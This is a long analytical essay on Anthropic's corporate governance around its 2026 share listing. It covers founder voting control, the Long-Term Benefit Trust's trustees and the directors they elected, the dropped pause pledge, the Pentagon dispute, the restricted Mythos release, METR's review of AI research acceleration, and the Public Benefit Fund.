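The best argument for founder control is that Anthropic will probably need to sell much more stock. The founders' combined stake was close to the level needed to block an attempt to remove the trust, and each new sale would have diluted it. Without the Class F share, investors might eventually have gathered enough votes to remove the trustees after an expensive safety decision.

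Founder control also stops investors from using a temporary fall in the share price to sell Anthropic to a company that cares less about safety. The founders know the technology well and have worked on the company's mission longer than any public shareholder. McQue reported that Dario Amodei said before the opening bell on Nasdaq that an obsession with safety and public benefit had been "built into Anthropic's DNA."

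The founders' small stakes support both sides of the argument. Investors usually worry when executives have many votes and few shares, because the executives' mistakes mostly lose other people's money. But a founder with a small stake may also find it easier to accept a loss for the sake of safety. If delaying a model's release reduced Anthropic's value by $100 billion, a founder who owned 2% would lose about $2 billion and other shareholders would lose the rest. Even so, the prospect of losing $2 billion could tempt a founder to release the model, particularly one who had already decided that releasing it would benefit the world.

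The Class F share adds less protection than its 50.1% might suggest, because the trust already prevented investors from electing a majority of the board. The share gave the founders control of the three other elected seats and of general votes such as those on mergers, and it strengthened their position in any fight over the trust itself. Control of the seats and votes mainly restrains investors, but the founders could also use their stronger position against the trustees, who are supposed to hold them to the mission.

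Anthropic could have reduced this danger by counting the founders' special votes only against proposals to weaken the trust. The founders could then have stopped investors from abolishing it without gaining extra power to abolish it themselves. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic instead gave the founders a more general power and made the employees the main check on its use.

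## How independent the trustees are and how they have used their powers

Nine people have served as trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust since 2023, and five of them have left. The trust gained the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors in November 2024. Directors elected by the trust first held a majority of the board in April 2026, but they lost it 38 days later when one of them resigned. No public record shows the trustees opposing Anthropic's management.

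### Who has served

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of a term |
| Zachary Robinson | Chief executive, Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026, at the end of a term |
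| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024, to join the US AI Safety Institute |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026, to become an Anthropic executive |
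| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

The trust has not had its full five members since Matheny left in December 2023. Kahn reported that Stubbs filled one of two open seats, and the other was still vacant in late October.

These vacancies have left very few people to exercise the trust's main power. The trust had only three members each time one of its directors joined the board. If the trustees decide by majority vote, two people could have made each choice, although some of the searches probably began when there were more trustees. Shah is the only trustee who was serving at the time of every appointment.

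### The directors they elected

| Director | Background | Joined | Trust-elected directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 | 1 of 4 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | 2 of 5 |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | February 13, 2026 | 3 of 6 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | April 14, 2026 | 4 of 7 |

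When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board. The company had promised this by 2027, so it was early, but the trust had been entitled to a majority for 17 months. When Anthropic announced the Series G on February 12, the day before Liddell joined, the trust had elected only two of the five directors.

The delay suggests that the trustees saw no urgent problem with the board. If they had distrusted management in late 2024, they would have had a strong reason to immediately fill the board seats they controlled. They may also have lacked time, since the three trustees serving then, Shah, Bahl and Robinson, each ran another organization.

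It is unclear whether the trust elected Liddell, because the announcement of his appointment did not say who chose him. loops assumes that shareholders elected the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, and infers from this that the trust elected Liddell. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust in online forums, drew the same conclusion at first. He later accepted Zach Stein-Perlman's suggestion that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee.

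If Stein-Perlman is right, the board majority that Anthropic attributed to the trust in April included the company's president, and the trust had placed only three people from outside management on the seven-member board. Anthropic's April announcement lists all seven directors but does not identify the four it attributes to the trust. The table follows loops's account, which fits the seats described in the September charter.

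Kreps resigned on May 22. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. By loops's count, his departure left three trust-elected directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break ties. loops adds that the chief executive cannot break ties when he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have used this power to settle a dispute over releasing a model, but not to save his own job.

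Anthropic announced its Series H six days after Kreps left and submitted its draft registration statement four days after that. It amended its charter in September. Kreps's seat was still empty on October 7, when loops urged the trust to fill it, and KSL's report on the public filing later that month named no successor. The trust's appointees therefore made up at most half of the board during most of the preparations for the listing, when Anthropic was also planning the founders' voting majority.

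The trustees might have used a full majority to bargain over the founders' new powers, or they might have supported the plan. But if Kreps's seat was still vacant at the listing, it may have become the one trust seat that needs the nominating committee's consent. In that case, by waiting, the trustees may have given up the chance to choose Kreps's replacement on their own.

### Cuéllar's move from trustee to executive

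Cuéllar became a trustee on January 21, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), he was planning to leave the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research center and a scholarship program. He had also helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, so he knew the kind of policy questions Anthropic faced.

Tino Cuéllar had been a trustee for about six and a half months when Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer on August 4 (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) describes him as the company's "global face".

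Anthropic still listed him as a trustee on July 9, when it announced Bernanke's appointment, so at most 26 days passed between his leaving the trust and becoming an executive. While he was a trustee, the trust elected Narasimhan and perhaps Liddell, who both now help supervise the management team he joined.

How serious the conflict was depends partly on when he and Anthropic began discussing the job. If they began in the spring, he was negotiating with executives while helping to choose the directors who oversee them. If the company approached him in late July and he resigned at once, the talks barely overlapped with his time as a trustee.

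The move also shows current and future trustees that they could get a senior job at Anthropic. The trust's rules forbid trustees from having a financial interest in the company, such as shares, but a senior job can provide one because executives' pay at technology companies usually includes stock. A trustee who hopes for such a job can therefore gain a great deal by staying on good terms with Anthropic's executives.

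American law deals with a similar problem among auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. If a company hires a member of its audit team as chief executive or finance chief, the accounting firm generally cannot audit that company until a year after that person last worked on the audit. The rule is meant to stop auditors from going easy on a client they hope will hire them. A one-year rule for trustees would have kept Cuéllar out of the executive post until the summer of 2027.

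Such a rule would have drawbacks. Anthropic would lose the chance to hire people who already understand its mission, and some candidates might refuse to become trustees. Cuéllar may also argue for the trust's concerns more effectively inside management than he could from outside. There is no public evidence that he favored management while he was a trustee. But the trustees' independence is supposed to reassure outsiders who cannot observe their decisions, and a direct move into management weakens that reassurance even if he did nothing wrong.

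### Conflict rules and pay

Anthropic has announced little about trustees' finances beyond the rules against owning shares and receiving profits. The notice of Bernanke's appointment does not state how much trustees are paid or mention a waiting period before a trustee can work for the company. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement calls the trustees "financially disinterested" but also omits both details.

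The trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit in October, would normally contain a fuller set of rules. Whatever it now provides, either no waiting period of a month or more applied to Cuéllar in August, or someone waived it.

Matheny left in 2023 because RAND's work on public policy might have conflicted with his role at the trust, even though RAND did not own or manage Anthropic. The trust was stricter about that possible conflict than it was less than three years later, when a trustee went to work for Anthropic, the company he had been helping to oversee.

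A modest fee for serving as a trustee is unlikely to influence Bernanke, who has had a long and successful career, but a large one could make a less wealthy trustee reluctant to risk losing the position. Management cannot simply dismiss a critic, because the other trustees decide on reappointment, but it could state its preferences when they consult it about new trustees.

### How close the trustees are to management

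Anthropic's leaders helped choose the first trustees and still meet candidates. According to Anthropic, Fontaine said when he joined that his conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had shown him that the company took AI's risks seriously. Dario Amodei welcomed him and said he had long believed that democracies must keep the lead in responsible AI development.

Candidates talk with Anthropic's leaders before becoming trustees, and this process probably favors people who already trust those leaders. A candidate who thought the company should stop building larger models would be unlikely to get an offer, or to want one. Still, it is normal for candidates to meet the people running an organization before agreeing to oversee it, and a trustee who disliked them from the start might be of little use.

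Trustees can also take part in the company's own work. Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. This gives him a direct source of information and gives the company his expertise, but he may later have to judge work he helped produce.

The trustees' standing outside Anthropic gives them a form of independence that no charter can. The Next Web's *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (2026) points out that having someone of Bernanke's stature as a trustee makes it riskier for the company to ignore the trust. If he resigned and explained that management had hidden a danger, newspapers and regulators would pay attention, and neither the founders nor investors could use their votes to prevent it. Fontaine and Stubbs also have established careers outside Anthropic and could leave without much damage to their reputations.

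### Whether the trust still has AI safety expertise

The current trustees cover three of the four kinds of expertise that Anthropic promises in its registration statement. Fontaine clearly knows national security, Bernanke has long experience in public policy, and Shah runs a large nonprofit. None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety.

Christiano, the trust's leading technical specialist, worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Matheny had also spent years studying the risks of advanced technology. Kingston quotes Stein-Perlman, who worried that the trust had lost both experts without replacing them and was also electing directors from outside the field. By September 2026, Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano also attends meetings of OpenAI's commercial board as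 a non-voting observer.

Kingston thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but was weaker on the danger of people losing control of AI. He acknowledged one sign of interest in the subject, which was Bernanke's endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The endorsement shows that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but it does not give him the skills to examine a safety test.

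Stubbs became a trustee after Kingston wrote. He was on a team that discovered the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and he serves on JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. He has also written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI when a model can answer the same question differently each time. This background makes him better prepared than most people to question experimental results. Daniela Amodei praised his willingness to follow evidence against his field's prevailing view. But he is a physicist, and he would probably need a specialist in AI safety to tell him which results to question.

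Anthropic counters that powerful AI will affect much more than technology, including health, international security and democratic institutions. A trust made up entirely of AI researchers might overlook a threat to the banking system or misjudge how governments would react to a new model. The trustees also only need to find directors who will ask Anthropic's many safety researchers good questions.

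This is a good reason to include generalists, but a weak reason for having no AI safety specialist among four trustees. The trust's directors, Narasimhan, Liddell and Hastings, have no background in AI safety research. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he understands a business that must test its products before selling them. But all three must rely heavily on employees or outside experts when the founders disagree with a warning.

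The current trustees are generalists, so Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a good governance body fits them. They could quickly add technical expertise by giving their vacant seat to a specialist, who could not outvote the others but could tell them when management's answer to a technical question was incomplete.

### What the trustees are known to have done

The trustees' clearest achievement is electing directors. When Bahl and Robinson left in January, Shah credited them with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. By Anthropic's count, Narasimhan's appointment gave the board its first majority of trust-appointed directors. These appointments changed who supervises management, but none is known to have gone against management's wishes.

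Neither the trustees nor Anthropic has published a record of the trustees' meetings or of their advice to the board and management. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models grow more capable. The October 2024 version required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but the board could go ahead even if the trustees objected.

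Loops found that the trustees' right to advance notice covers the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If the company planned to hand such a model to a foreign partner, for example, the trustees could ask for more information, urge their directors to vote against the transfer, or replace a director who refused to listen. Notice given after the deal was signed would be much less useful. No public source describes a case in which the trustees received such a notice and acted on it.

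The one reported case of trustees influencing a particular product concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to an account attributed to the Financial Times, the trustees encouraged the company to limit its release. Anthropic restricted access to the model. The Next Web reported in July that Mythos had alarmed financial regulators, who were monitoring it for threats to the banking system.

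This is the best public evidence that the trustees take part in important safety decisions, but it is weak evidence that they constrain management. Showing that would require evidence that Anthropic's leaders had wanted a wider release and changed their minds because of the trustees. "Encouraged" could equally describe trustees who supported a decision the leaders had already made. Even then, their support might later have made it harder for management to give in to customers who wanted access.

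### What their silence can prove

The trustees' record since 2024 only partly answers Stein-Perlman's doubts in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The elections show that the trust can appoint directors, but stockholders had little reason to object to a founder of Netflix or the head of a large drug company. The trustees are not known to have removed a director, and the reasons given for the five trustees' departures do not include a disagreement with the company.

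Bahl and Robinson both praised Anthropic's leaders when they left. This is a little reassuring, because a trustee leaving in anger would probably have refused to provide a statement. But the statements appeared in a company announcement, where criticism is unlikely, and they don't rule out that the other trustees had declined to reappoint Bahl or Robinson.

The lack of public disputes between the trust and management is weak evidence of whether the trust is strong, because a strong trust would also settle most disputes privately. Suppose an observer thinks the trust is equally likely to be strong or powerless, and that a strong trust would have a 10% chance of making any serious dispute public, while a powerless one would never do so. If one such dispute has occurred and stayed private, the observer should lower the chance that the trust is strong only from 50% to about 47%. After five private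 disputes, the chance would be about 37%.

The calculation depends on how many serious disputes there have been, which outsiders do not know. If the trustees and management have agreed about everything important, the silence is almost no evidence of who would prevail in a dispute. The silence would be more worrying if Anthropic had repeatedly taken risks that independent trustees could be expected to oppose.

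The trustees could make it clearer what their silence means without revealing confidential plans. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets aside two pages near the end for their commentary. Each year they could state there how often they met, whether the company had refused them any information, and whether it had made a major safety decision against their advice. Shareholders and the public would then learn of any such dispute, and trustees who signed a statement that there was none would be staking their reputations on it.

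## Whether Anthropic has given up money for its mission

Between February and October 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term that the US military demanded, restricted access to one of its most powerful models, and announced plans to commit 5% of its shares to public causes. It also withdrew its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind.

If Dario Amodei turns down money because he cares about the mission, that shows he is willing to give up money, but not that anything would stop a successor who wanted it. A case in which the directors blocked a release that the chief executive had proposed would be better evidence of a constraint. Some of Anthropic's costly decisions may also have been good business, in which case they are weak evidence even of a willingness to give up money.

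### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

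On February 24, 2026, 12 days after announcing the Series G, Anthropic dropped that promise. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's detailed safety plans are now public goals on which it grades itself, and Anthropic (2026) calls them "nonbinding". It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outsiders review it in some circumstances.

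Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- The federal government had done little about AI safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

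Anthropic also argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. In an announcement quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company said that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful companies stopped while others continued.

The first reason supports writing a clearer trigger for a pause. The third is harder to accept as a reason for dropping the promise, because a promise to pause when safeguards are unavailable matters most when they are impossible to provide. Anthropic's best argument is therefore the one about rivals, but it also serves the company's business, since a long pause would have left it selling aging models while still paying for computers. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost.

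In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many of them now expected it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. The change probably reduced trust in Anthropic, but there is no sign that it reduced revenue.

The trustees may have discussed the change, since the board was supposed to consult them about amendments, but no public source describes their advice.

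One director defended the new policy in public and, according to Semafor, preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. The old promise was meant to bind Anthropic's leaders in a similar way, even if they changed their minds.

The company can easily amend the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April 2 and July 8. Some of the changes may have been minor or may have made the policy stricter, but a successor could use the same process to weaken it.

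### The dispute with the Pentagon

Two days after dropping the pause, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions in its national security contracts, which prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives a chronology from a court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, the day Anthropic published its new policy, he met Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

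Accepting would have served Anthropic's immediate commercial interest. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount within a year, it would have been only about 1.4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February.

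But the refusal put much more business at risk. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the department's systems. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational harm, according to CGTN (2026). They had a reason to emphasize the damage, because a company that asks a court for urgent protection usually has to show that it would otherwise be harmed.

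The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's action in March and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, writing that "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

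The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it declined to suspend that designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

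The surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. MeriTalk explained in April that defense contractors cannot use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, and that other government agencies could keep working with the company during the litigation. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. Some contractors may therefore avoid Claude even where the law allows it.

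Anthropic warned investors in October that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. But its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May, so any loss was small compared with its growth. Investors also paid a much higher price in the Series H round despite the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value the stock less because of Anthropic's public benefit status, to which the dispute had arguably drawn attention again.

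The refusal has a plausible commercial explanation. Anthropic needs researchers who could easily move to a rival, and many of them may have joined because of its principles. Foreign customers might distrust a company that let the US government use its models for mass surveillance, and a fatal error by an autonomous weapon could have ruined Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic could also expect to replace a $200 million contract quickly.

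However, these benefits were uncertain in February, while the threat from the government was immediate. Anthropic also kept its position after losing in court in April and again in September. This makes the dispute the best evidence that its current leaders will risk a large loss for a principle.

The refusal is much weaker evidence about the safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion, the company refused two days after its chief executive received an ultimatum. No public account describes a board vote or advice from the trustees. The company also did not need its legal form to refuse, since the directors of any corporation can turn down a customer whose terms they consider harmful to the business.

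In the same week, Anthropic kept two restrictions that affected one customer and gave up its promise to pause, which could have stopped its main business. The restrictions were also easier to apply, because it is usually clear whether a planned use involves mass surveillance, while the tests for a pause had proved ambiguous.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, although a wide release seemed to be in its commercial interest. The trustees reportedly encouraged it to limit access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how someone looking only at public models could see Mythos as a sudden jump in capability. A company that holds back a model so far ahead of its predecessors gives rivals time to catch up before most customers can buy it.

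Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it gave up by restricting the release, and the cost depends on what else it could do with the same chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wide release would have earned $1 billion in a quarter, and that the chips earned $800 million running other Claude models instead. The restriction would then have cost $200 million. Anthropic was short of computing power for much of 2026, so it probably had other profitable uses for much of the capacity a wide release would have needed.

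Restricting Mythos may also have helped Anthropic sell its other models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company's advances in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new business customers. News that a model was too dangerous for general release is powerful advertising for Anthropic's technology, and a careful release reassures banks and governments. A major cyberattack using Mythos could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions on all of Anthropic's models. An ordinary company might have limited the release for these reasons alone.

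A model that outsiders cannot buy can still be very valuable to Anthropic, because the company can use it itself. In August, Anthropic said it used its most capable models extensively for its own research and engineering, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its products.

A model with a limited release can also still be dangerous. Limiting release mainly addresses misuse by criminals and hostile governments. Another danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that some kinds of misalignment were less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through its own. Limiting internal use would have been a greater sacrifice than limiting sales, because Anthropic's plan for staying ahead depends on AI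 that helps with research.

The trustees reportedly gave advice about Mythos, the closest the trust has come to affecting a product, but nobody has reported that the advice changed the leaders' minds.

### How fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research

Outsiders can judge Anthropic's caution only if they know what its internal models can do. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That number mattered because a doubling of the pace of progress was the core of a warning threshold in its own policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic would meet the threshold if two things were true:

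1. It observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. Automation of that research, and not just more computing power, could plausibly explain the increase.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, compared the public report with a private version and published its findings on November 5 in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low. But it concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

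The two versions differed partly in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added privately that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet a factor of 2" was true of that figure, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

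METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It subjectively attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI.

The public could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

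Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, replied for the company that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

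Both of McCandlish's reasons favor secrecy about research methods, which protects Anthropic's lead and may also slow a dangerous race. The redactions are therefore not evidence that the company puts one aim above the other. McCandlish also oversees the safety policy and is one of the seven founders who decide how to cast the Class F share's votes, two roles that a stricter structure might separate.

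Anthropic's financial incentive in August is less clear. Evidence of rapid acceleration might have excited investors before the listing, because Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that improves AI. But crossing a published warning threshold could have alarmed regulators and customers. The cautious wording may simply have reflected honest doubt about a number very close to two.

Anthropic took a commercial risk by letting METR investigate it. From August 12 to October 29, it gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, and let METR control the conclusions. METR published its criticism less than two weeks before Anthropic priced its shares. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing this, while urging Congress to look at the full report and subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic is not known to have lost money as a result, and investors paid more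 than the advertised price range.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended registration statement of November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Outside scrutiny may have hastened that admission, although the company could have reached the same view on its own. No public source describes what the trustees or the board did about the August wording.

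### Slowing down alone

Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stop. In 2026, the company held that the industry should slow down together. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed laws requiring the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

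Mowshowitz interprets the October registration statement to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest only if its competitors do. The filing's cover commits Anthropic to balancing mission and profit, not to putting the mission first. But Mowshowitz titled one part of his commentary "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits".

Anthropic was franker about the dangers than companies usually are when they sell shares. Nolan counts about 94 pages on risks in a filing of roughly 300. In them, Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. These warnings do not commit the company to act. They also protect it from lawsuits, because shareholders who knew about a risk cannot easily complain that Anthropic hid it.

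Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believes this can justify building more powerful AI only if stopping would not reduce the danger much, or would increase it. The argument against one company pausing therefore depends on what its rivals would do. If they continued at the same speed, a pause would lose Anthropic its influence over how the technology develops and do little to reduce the danger.

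But if Anthropic paused, its competitors might not continue at the same speed. They watch Anthropic's progress, and its success gives their investors a reason to spend more. A pause by a leading developer could also persuade governments that the danger is real, as Anthropic once hoped its capability thresholds would. A short delay would not necessarily leave Anthropic unable to compete.

Even a short delay can lose a lot of progress, though, when models are improving quickly. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, a 90-day halt in progress would lose as much as a 180-day halt at the old pace. Going 90 days without the help of a new model would lose less than that, because researchers could continue with older models. If the same rule applied to Anthropic's rivals, they would lose time too, so the delay would hurt Anthropic's competitive position much less.

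This is the commercial explanation for Amodei's proposals. The proposed laws could also amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can afford evaluators and compliance staff more easily than small ones. But a government with the power to block training could use it against Anthropic, and a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to volunteer for that while it was improving so quickly.

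Anthropic has so far given up little money by calling for a slowdown. Voluntarily waiting 60 days before using its next model for research would better test whether it will give up money for its mission, especially if a rival did not do the same.

### The Public Benefit Fund

The largest sacrifice Anthropic has offered is a stake in the company. On October 18, eight days before its registration statement became public, it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it said it would commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

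At the offer price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion, or 375 times the value of the Pentagon contract. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups. Anthropic's example was workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The table shows how the fund could grow if the baseline is $1 trillion, steps are measured from that baseline, and the board approves every addition.

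| Value of Anthropic | Fund's stake | Value of the fund's stake | Value left for other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 trillion | 5% | $50 billion | $950 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 7% | $105 billion | $1,395 billion |
| $2.0 trillion | 9% | $180 billion | $1,820 billion |
| $2.5 trillion | 11% | $275 billion | $2,225 billion |

Other shareholders still gain as the company grows, but the fund takes a larger and larger part of the gain. When the value rises from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, the fund receives $55 billion of the extra $500 billion, or 11%. From $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion, it receives $95 billion, or 19%. If each step instead required a 50% rise from the previous one, the second addition would come at $2.25 trillion.

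The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic controls it. Shareholders therefore bear the cost when the fund gives its shares away, not while it holds them. If investors own 95 shares and the fund owns five, the investors still own the whole company, because they own the fund through Anthropic. If the fund then gives its five shares to a charity, the investors' part falls to 95%, and someone who had owned 1% of the company now owns 0.95%.

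Once the fund has given away the first 5%, all shareholders bear the cost in proportion to their holdings. Based on their stakes after the listing, Amazon and Google would together bear about $21 billion of the $75 billion, and the seven founders perhaps $10 billion. Anthropic had already announced the plan when people bought shares in November, so those buyers may have paid less for them, which would leave earlier shareholders with most of the cost.

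Public benefit law probably matters more here than in the other cases. Delaware lets ordinary companies make charitable gifts of reasonable size, but a shareholder could plausibly attack a gift of $75 billion as excessive. Anthropic's directors can defend it as part of the company's purpose, and a shareholder vote makes it legally safer. The trust could matter too, because its four directors, voting together, could approve or refuse each additional 2%.

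Anthropic may also gain from the fund. Anger about lost jobs could lead to higher taxes or strict regulation, and a company that pays displaced workers may face less of that anger. The announcement was also good publicity shortly before the share sale. However, Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

The commitment is weaker than an immediate gift to an independent foundation. Anthropic said it chose to give through a company it owns so that it could adjust how it gives. That flexibility could also let future managers spend slowly or choose causes that help the business. The board can also decline to add the extra 2%, even if Anthropic's value doubles.

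### What an unwilling successor could undo

If Dario Amodei retired and the board appointed a chief executive who cared mainly about growth, the new chief executive could offer the Pentagon a contract without the two restrictions and sell a dangerous model to more customers. Neither step would require a shareholder vote. The directors could also change the Responsible Scaling Policy again and stop adding shares to the fund.

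The trust-elected directors could still object to any of this, or dismiss the new chief executive. But they would have to choose to act, because no known rule makes the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons permanent. Amodei's refusal in February might make it embarrassing for a successor to give in, and employees might resist, but a sufficiently determined chief executive could do so anyway.

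A few commitments would be harder to reverse. The fund could not easily recover shares it had already given to an independent charity. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A successor would still have to publish such a framework, but it could contain weaker promises than the current one.
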